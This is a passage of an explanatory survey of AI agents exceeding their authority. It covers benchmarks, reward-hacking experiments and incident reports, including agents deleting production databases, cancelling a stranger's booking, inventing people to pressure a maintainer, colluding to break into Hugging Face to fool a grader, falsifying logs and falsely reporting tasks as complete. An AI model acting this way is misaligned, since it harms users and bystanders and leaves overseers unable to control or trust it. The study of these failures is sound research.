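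Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases of this kind from forums, news reports, legal documents and research, and turned them into a benchmark, AuthorizationBench. Each task includes the user's instruction, the results that count as finishing, and specific actions that the instruction does not authorise. A judge model checks separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it overreached. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finishes the task by finding the right fix, but it overreaches by also posting a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

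In the mildest example, an agent acts in its user's name without permission by adding a reaction to the user's own pull request, a proposal to change shared code. This causes no safety or privacy harm, but Zhang and colleagues count it as overreach because users lose control over what an agent does for them. Users may also have to answer for the action at work.

The researchers sorted the pressures behind their cases into 14 triggers. Five come from the user's side: an instruction with a vague scope, a phrase with two plausible meanings, an instruction that no longer applies, conflicting goals with no ranking, and a standing setting that contradicts the current request. Seven arise from ordinary surroundings. An agent may carry over information from another session, lose track of a limiting detail in a large amount of material, or notice an urgent item next to the one it should handle. The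 approved procedure may take longer than a shortcut, the software's documentation may be out of date, or social norms may have shifted. A person without authority may also make an extra step sound reasonable. The remaining two triggers, a planted command and a forged approval, are malicious.

Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the trigger. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort (roughly, how much a model works through a problem before acting) and in three versions of the software that runs the agent's loop. Agents could finish every task without overreaching, but no access control blocked the unauthorised action. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

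| Model | Overreach at low effort | Overreach at high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning reduced overreach in GPT-5.6 Sol and increased it in Claude Sonnet 5, and the overall rate hardly changed. Rates also varied with the surrounding software, with GPT-5.6 Sol overreaching in about 14% of runs in two of the programs and 18.9% in the third. Agents that failed at the task could also overreach. When a user asked for a sales-style target figure that should have been in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before answering.

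The 19.2% includes runs on tasks that contained malicious material (118 of the 286), so it does not measure byproduct behaviour alone. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than with planted material (17.6%). One possible reason is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, but an urgent-looking file beside the right one has nothing suspicious about it.

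Another set of 91 task pairs bears on the theory that agents weigh harm against success. In one version of each task, the unauthorised action would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or financial loss, and in the other it would not. An agent that gave harm much weight should overreach far less often in the harmful version. Agents overreached 17.9% of the time in the harmful version and 20.8% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only model to show a clear drop, from 24.4% to 17.9%. Either most of the models gave the harm little weight, or they never recognised that the action needed a decision.

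Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Asking may not explain the difference, since an agent that asks may be more careful anyway. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overreached and contacted the user, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action. The simulated user was also always available, which made asking much easier than it would be in an office where the owner is in a meeting.

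Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each agent (a combination of model and software). In 24.3% of the pairings of agent and task, the agent overreached at least once. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, the figure would have been about 47%. The failures therefore seem to recur with particular tasks and agents, which makes them easier to find by testing than random lapses would be.

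The benchmark may miss overreach, because the judge checks only for actions that the researchers listed in advance. Its verdicts on those actions matched a human reviewer's in 97 of 100 runs. Each run lasted about five minutes at most, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for days. The 44 original cases came from public sources in English, which over-represent failures that people thought were worth posting.

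### Unclear authority and false reports

The simulated user in AuthorizationBench is one person whose wishes never change. Real agents often deal with several people, not all of whom have the right to give them orders. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, a chat service, persistent memory and their own files. Some agents carried out requests from people other than their owners. An agent that takes orders from whoever wrote to it last can exceed its mandate by doing what that person asked.

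*Agents of Chaos* reports several cases in which an agent said a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour from a researcher's experience: models stop early, claim to have finished and play down problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program cannot easily check. Neither source gives a rate for this behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* was a search for failures, sometimes by adversarial means, and the Redwood account is one user's judgement.

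False reports make other harm harder to discover. An owner who reads only the final message will not learn that the agent deleted the wrong folder or did nothing. False reports can also distort experiments. Zhang and colleagues told their completion judge to accept an agent's closing summary as evidence if it explicitly reported the result. A human reviewer checked 100 of the judge's completion verdicts and agreed with all of them, so the effect was probably small there, but without such a check a judge could easily mistake a confident report for finished work.

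### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents also read one another's work, so one agent can copy another's shortcut. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was one model session that submitted work, and about 16,000 of them used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in writing before running it.

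Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that accepted only a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, but it cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer to pass the test.

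When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating was still banned, but 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they were given that sentence. Among team members with an empty record and without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

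After a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents might treat the acceptance as permission, or they might simply learn a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Agents can still learn the method from a rejected cheat if it stays visible in the record.

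Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed each agent the latest code from six neighbours. No label marked any submission as accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

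Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. A chat message identifying the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84 when the record had no labels. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted.

These rates come only from programming tasks, and the situation was unusually tempting because no honest solution could pass the test and, in most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Still, under the same ban on cheating, one model's cheating rate ranged from 7% to 94% depending on what else it could read, so testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

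### Comparing models

Rankings of models need the same caution. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker in December that includes a test of reward hacking. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

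Gray Swan sells security testing and monitoring and runs private evaluations for AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the subject and possibly in some of the companies it ranks. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps control of the findings and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. It also releases the results for others to examine.

The differences between the top and bottom of this ranking are too large to dismiss, but each score depends heavily on the scenarios. If all 25 count equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of cheating at 11%, and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, had 39%. Opus 5.5 also cheated in none of Vaid's cases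 and 4.1% of Gray Swan's. All three of its rates can be correct, because each depends on the test's scenarios as well as the model.

Even the ranking of models can change between experiments. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, whereas the Claude model in Vaid's own tests was the most honest of those tested. Anyone choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from a test that resembles that job than from a general ranking.

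### Elicitation rates and base rates

All of these figures are elicitation rates: shares of test cases, built to provoke a behaviour, in which the behaviour appears. A company that wants to know how often its agents will cause harm needs a base rate, the frequency in ordinary use. The two are related by

$$b = p\,e + (1-p)\,r$$

where *b* is the base rate, *p* is the share of ordinary tasks that resemble the test cases, *e* is the elicitation rate, and *r* is the rate of harm in all other tasks.

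Suppose that *e* is 70% and that other tasks never lead to harm. If one ordinary task in 7,000 resembles the test cases, the base rate is 0.7 ÷ 7,000, or one case in 10,000 tasks. If one in 70 does, the base rate is one in 100. The experiment measures *e* but not *p*, so its result is consistent with both base rates.

For AutoElicit, even *e* is lower than the headline rate. Jones and colleagues counted a seed as successful if any of up to ten wordings led to harm, whereas a user normally sends one. If every wording had an independent 12% chance of causing harm, ten attempts would succeed about 72% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, since each built on the last, but the first wording accounted for only 14% to 31% of the successes, depending on the set-up.

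The tasks that the researchers dropped give a rough idea of how often harm occurred without any rewording. For Haiku, 58 of the 66 original tasks passed the filter, which implies that the other 8 each caused harm at least once in five runs, so at least 8 of the 330 runs (2.4%) were harmful. This figure is much closer to ordinary use than 72.5%, but it is not a base rate, because the researchers chose tasks in which serious harm was plausible, and a model judged the outcomes.

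Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That holds only if the user's tasks resemble the 286 in the benchmark, which are all based on cases in which an agent had already overreached. Someone who mostly asks for report summaries may see this far less often.

A low base rate can still mean frequent harm. At one case in 10,000 tasks, a company whose agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day would average five cases a day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a similar point from Gray Swan, that small rates of cheating add up because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. But applying that calculation to real work requires knowing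 how often such work offers an opportunity as tempting as the ones in the test, which can be measured only from records of real work.

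## Incident reports: what happened and why

Most public records of agents at work exist because something went wrong. An incident report can show that harm occurs even when no researcher has set up the conditions, and it often identifies which parts of the surrounding system allowed the harm. But it usually comes from someone with an interest in how the incident is seen, such as a customer with a complaint or a supplier protecting its reputation.

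### Replit: a live database wiped during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025, he was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from descriptions in plain language. He first wrote about the service on 12 July, and on 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his production database, which held the live data. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

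Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. A file of standing instructions also told the agent to make no changes without permission and to show him every proposed change first. According to the agent's messages, which Lemkin published, it saw a database that appeared empty and ran a command on it without asking. In them, the agent does not explain why the database looked empty before the command ran, so the exact sequence remains uncertain. The leaders of the OWASP list describe the episode as a maintenance task that the agent invented, but Lemkin's account includes no such task.

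The freeze was only an instruction, with no technical control to enforce it. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin complains that the product offers no way to enforce a freeze and that the agent broke his again seconds after he had posted about it. Many retellings include his remark that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects those warnings with the freeze, whereas The Register quotes the remark after describing a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Either way, the agent acted against clear instructions.

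The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes product documentation that describes a rollback covering database changes. Lemkin called the agent's statement a lie, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may simply have produced a plausible answer about a feature it had no information about. That would not explain the fake data and reports that, according to Lemkin, had been covering up bugs earlier that day.

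The lasting harm was smaller than the headlines suggested. Lemkin clarified that the data were real but the application was a demonstration, according to the German technology site heise online. The site also reports that he lost about 100 hours of work, although SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he had spent building before the deletion. It is unclear how much of that work the rollback saved.

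Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. Replit had been using the same database for previews, testing and live data, so any mistake during development could affect the live records. Masad announced separate databases, better recovery tools and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that he also offered Lemkin a refund. Separating the databases protects the live data even from an agent that ignores its instructions. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode will enforce a code freeze.

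### PocketOS: nine seconds and a broad access token

The deletion at PocketOS on 24 April 2026 followed a similar course, and the cloud provider published a fairly detailed technical account of it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can safely try changes.

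According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a problem with a credential. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an access token, a string of characters that gives a program permission to use a service. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, apparently to fix the credential problem. The volume held the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and no step required a person's confirmation.

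Rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car. Crane's staff began to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane published a timeline of the first 30 hours on 25 April and announced the recovery the next day (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The disruption therefore lasted somewhat longer than the 30 hours most reports mention.

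Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens with different levels of access, and the narrowest can be limited to one environment of one project. The token on Crane's computer covered the whole account, though Techzine reports that Crane had meant it for a limited function. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted a production volume, whatever the agent had concluded.

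Railway also deleted volumes immediately when a program sent the request directly, as the agent did, while anyone who used its website had 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway had built the direct route for automated scripts, whose authors decide in advance what to delete, but an agent decides while it is running. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

Crane first believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable to the customer, but Railway also kept disaster copies at another site. For more than a day, PocketOS's staff could not see or use any of these copies. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Crane and Railway both said afterwards that the data were back, and Tom's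 Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, so Techzine's early report that several months of data could not be fully recovered is out of date.

Other customers could not count on the same result. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. That answer is hard to reconcile with Railway keeping disaster copies for every customer. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the attention may have helped him.

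The companies disagree about who was at fault. Crane says he used the best model on sale and wrote explicit safety rules into the project's settings, and he blames the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it makes those connections safe. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything, but also acknowledged the missing delay. Railway also has a commercial interest, and Abdelwahab recommends the company's own agent and tools as the safer means of access. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the two companies best placed to explain what the agent was doing.

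### A gym booking in Melbourne

The third case did far less damage, but it harmed a stranger. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a software developer in Melbourne had asked his personal AI assistant, which ran on the open-source agent OpenClaw, to book him into a fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit.

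For another class, the user was fourth on the waiting list. ITWeb reports that when he asked the agent whether it could move him up, it replied that it already had. While testing what the system would allow, it had removed the person in first place. The booking system checked whether users were entitled to make a reservation, but not whether the reservations they cancelled were their own. The agent could not undo the cancellation when the user asked it to.

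Accounts of the request differ, and the difference changes what the agent did wrong. In ITWeb's version, the user asked what was possible and the agent acted instead of just answering, the same mistake the agent in the AuthorizationBench example made with Emily's emails. In Axios' version, the user asked the agent to move him up, so its only mistake was the method it chose. In both versions the action did little for the user, since removing one person ahead of him would have moved him from fourth place to third.

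The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, responded the day after the report. ASD (2026) called the behaviour specification gaming, which means technically achieving an objective while defeating the user's intent. The agency's statement relies on the ABC's report, so it does not independently confirm the facts. The story came from the user, who works at an Australian AI company, according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026). He had no obvious reason to invent a story in which his own assistant misbehaved, but his work may also make him quicker than most people to interpret a booking error as a cyber attack.

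PocketOS could have given its agent narrower permissions, but the person who lost a place on the waiting list had not chosen to use an agent. Only the gym could have prevented the cancellation, by checking who owned the reservation.

### What an agent's confession is worth

After the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the users asked the agents to explain their actions, and the answers became the most quoted part of both stories. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. These answers are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did, even though they read like a person admitting a mistake.

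A language model writes such an explanation as it writes any other answer, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. By then the conversation includes a disaster, a list of broken rules and an angry user, so an abject apology fits well. Live Science notes that models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Lemkin asked his agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, which assumed it had done something wrong. In the PocketOS case, the agent quoted a rule against guessing and then admitted to guessing. It could have written that admission from the rule and the damage report, without any access to what had produced the command.

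In its confession, quoted by Fortune, the Replit agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had been using the service for about a week. In the same exchanges, it said that recovery was impossible, which was false. If the agent was wrong about facts that anyone can check, its account of its own state of mind deserves no more trust. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the database.

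Investigators can still test parts of an agent's explanation. The gym agent wrote that the booking system made no checks on cancelling other people's reservations, and a programmer can confirm or refute that by examining the system. Cursor's agent wrote that it had taken the volume for part of the staging environment. If so, it mistook live data for a test copy, as in the worked example on deletion. Railway's Abdelwahab similarly says that agents are often wrong about which system is live. But a mistake about the volume does not explain why Cursor's agent also looked outside its task for a way around the obstacle.

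Text that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, because it cannot be a reaction to the damage. It can still misrepresent how the model reached its decision, as Jones and colleagues warn. Neither Crane nor Lemkin published a full record of such text, but investigators did have such records for two incidents during tests in July 2026.

### AISI: real people drawn into a test

AISI tests what advanced models could do in the hands of an attacker. In July 2026 it set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data, for example. AISI ran the exercise 122 times. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour.

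On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented several people to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left offers of collaboration for other agents, some of which later used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

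In total, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. It attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine affected runs must therefore have been Mythos runs, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
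| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents picked up what earlier ones had left on the internet, so a single early run may have raised the count in later ones. A calculation that treats the runs as independent may therefore overstate the evidence for a difference between the models. It gives only about a 2% chance of a gap this large if both had the same underlying rate. The clean records of the other five models are also weak evidence that they rarely overstep. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that overstepped in one run out of ten would have a 39% chance of not overstepping in any of them.

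AISI lists several causes:

- The agents kept looking for a way to finish the task, including ways that their operators had not intended.
- The task was hard, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had not thought this necessary with models that had been through alignment training.

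The misconfigured prompts matter most for interpreting the result, because they turned a hard exercise into one that, as far as the agent could tell, had no legitimate solution. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that forbidden shortcuts increased most when the approved route was blocked. But AISI adds that some agents behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts can explain only part of the behaviour.

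It is also unclear whether the agents knew that the people were real. AISI describes the evidence as mixed, and its technical report refers to activity directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations" (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2026), which leaves the question open. An agent in a simulated network might reasonably assume that everything it encounters is part of the simulation. If it did, the deception was a failure to recognise where the exercise ended. An agent that knew the maintainer was real would be a more serious problem, because telling it where the exercise ended would not have changed its behaviour.

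Experts disagree about how much of this to attribute to the agents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people asked a system to hack and it hacked, and that talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because models from several developers have taken unauthorised routes even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. The two views do not conflict on the facts. Mitchell's argument accounts for the choice to hack and the permissive conditions, but not for inventing people to deceive a volunteer, which the exercise did not require. Ciaran Martin, founder of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the lack of monitoring.

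### OpenAI and Hugging Face: an attack to find out how the test was marked

The Hugging Face break-in was far larger, and it is the case with the best evidence of motive. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine it. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

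On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that around 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents assigned those targets could not succeed honestly, though nobody had intended to give them an impossible task.

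The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some, mostly those with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages on a system they all used. On 8 July, one agent set up what became the main message board, two days after OpenAI had wiped an earlier one. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, appointed coordinators and developed rules for who could change what. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, and obtained private records and code. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

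Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marker worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the marker would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, lists solutions to particular tasks and access to shared resources among the lesser reasons. Press accounts, including the one in Hindustan Times, usually describe the agents as looking for the answers to the exam.

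OpenAI had not set up any check on how an agent obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They had wrongly inferred such a check from the published paper on ExploitGym. Explaining this case requires both of the explanations for harmful steps, optimising for completion and misreading the situation. The agents pursued a passing mark with great persistence, and their misreading of how OpenAI awarded it led them into another company's systems.

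Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They also report that the agents joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. Clearer instructions would probably have made little difference, since the agents already understood the rule. The inclination to help may come from training, as one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings.

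Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own mark would not do that unless it had nothing to lose. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen an improperly obtained flag and believed the marker would fail them anyway, or because they had nearly used up their budget. Agents recruiting volunteers used this argument to persuade them. But others helped even though this hurt their own chances, which the simple scoring rule from the worked example does not predict.

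The attack spread much as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. Participation among agents on the board was about 20% until one agent demonstrated a way in, then rose above 90%. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own, but the other figures suggest very few. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%.

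Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about the automatic marker, and Greenblatt says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This finding about motive is less certain than the others. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model ran the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that their AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and warn that this may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was.

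OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could redact the report. METR took no payment, and the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also left out events after 13 July, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems.

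Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models had internet access by mistake, not because they had looked for a way out. In one, Hindustan Times reports, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Misreading is enough to explain this case, since the agent apparently believed it was attacking the target it had been given. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

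### Side effects of training

Two further cases are less obviously connected to any task. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model built by the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency in training and to open unauthorised connections to outside computers. According to Hindustan Times, they treated this as a significant safety concern. Mining uses a computer's processing power to earn digital money, so whoever pays for the machine bears the cost.

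ROME's mining resembles instrumental convergence, since money helps with almost any goal, but an agent learning to complete software tasks has no evident use for money, and mining takes computing power away from those tasks. The agent may equally have reproduced something in its training data about computers with spare capacity. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the mining ever raised the agent's reward. Further training would have strengthened the behaviour if it did, and otherwise the behaviour should have faded.

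On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after a context reset, in which it lost the text it had been working from. It did not run the scripts and sent no email. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as suggesting that the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions" meant to teach models to resist prompt injection, although OpenAI says it is uncertain.

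If OpenAI is right, a safety measure taught the model a harmful pattern. While being trained to recognise planted instructions, the model may have seen many that called for secretly forwarding email, a typical aim of such attacks. Once the agent had lost its real task, it might have continued with a script it had learned to associate with email. This explanation is conjecture, but it would make the scripts a byproduct of training rather than of the agent's task. That would affect the remedy, because better instructions or an easier way to report an obstacle cannot help an agent that is no longer pursuing its task.

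### What the cases have in common, and the limits of a case series

In five of the cases, the agent met an obstacle before it did harm: an apparently empty database at Replit, a credential problem at PocketOS, a full class in Melbourne, and exercises that were or seemed impossible at AISI and OpenAI. The agent also had more access than the task needed, and other systems accepted its actions without checking whether the operator wanted them. Written limits did not reliably help. Lemkin had ordered a freeze and OpenAI had ruled out other methods, while AISI had set no explicit limit on contact with outsiders. Where harm was prevented or reversed, the protection came from outside the agent, through a backup, a suspicious maintainer or a company that cut off access.

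Mistaken beliefs are almost as common in these incidents as obstacles. The agents at OpenAI were wrong about the marker, some of those at AISI were wrong about whether the task had a solution, and Opus 4.7 was wrong about its target. Cursor's agent may have been wrong about which database it was deleting. Such errors are especially dangerous when the agent also faces an obstacle, because the obstacle gives it a reason to take the harmful step and the error keeps it from recognising the harm.

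These patterns come from cases that people selected because they ended badly. If half of all long tasks ran into an obstacle, about half of all incidents would involve one even if obstacles had no effect on behaviour. To learn whether obstacles matter, we also need to count the agents that met one and stopped or asked for help, but those cases are not reported. The experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues includes that comparison, so it is better evidence than any of these incidents that obstacles are to blame. The incidents show that the same pattern also occurs outside experiments and can be expensive.

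The cases also cannot show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many databases coding agents worked on safely in the week PocketOS lost its own. Publicity also distorts the sample. Lemkin and Crane are founders who wrote about their losses on social media, while an employee whose agent has deleted a shared folder has reason to restore it quietly. Some victims never learn that an agent was involved. The person at the top of the gym's waiting list might have taken the cancellation for an ordinary computer error. Rates can be calculated for the two large test incidents, but 10 runs in 122 is the rate for hacking exercises with open internet access and the filters off. OpenAI told Scientific American that such conditions do not reflect ordinary use.

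A single incident can show much about how the software would have behaved under other conditions. A token limited to staging would have made the PocketOS deletion fail, and an ownership check would have protected the stranger's place in the queue. But one run cannot show whether the agents would then have given up, asked for help or found something else to delete. At OpenAI, the collaboration continued after the first message board was deleted, because other agents built a new one within two days.

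## Counts from real use: what users report agents doing

Some people whose agents misbehave never complain, and most of those who do post on a forum. Researchers have begun to collect these posts by the hundred thousand. The posts mostly concern ordinary work rather than tests, and they include annoyances too minor for newspapers to report.

### What Reddit users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, coding assistants and language models. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent departs from how the user expected it to carry out a task. Falsely claiming to have solved a programming problem counts as a delegation failure, but being unable to solve it does not.

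The researchers first read posts until they found 120 that described a failure, 15 from each community, and sorted these into categories. A language model then searched larger samples for kinds of failure missing from the list, and a researcher reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, and the finished taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23.

A classifier built on the same language model then labelled the whole collection. It found failures in 4,367 posts (2.7%), some of which described several, for a total of 6,623 failure instances. To check the labels, two researchers independently coded 95 posts without seeing the classifier's answers. Averaged across categories, 95% of the classifier's labels were correct, but it found only 66% of the labels the researchers settled on. Mittal and colleagues had chosen a strict setting to keep false cases few, accepting that it would miss some real ones.

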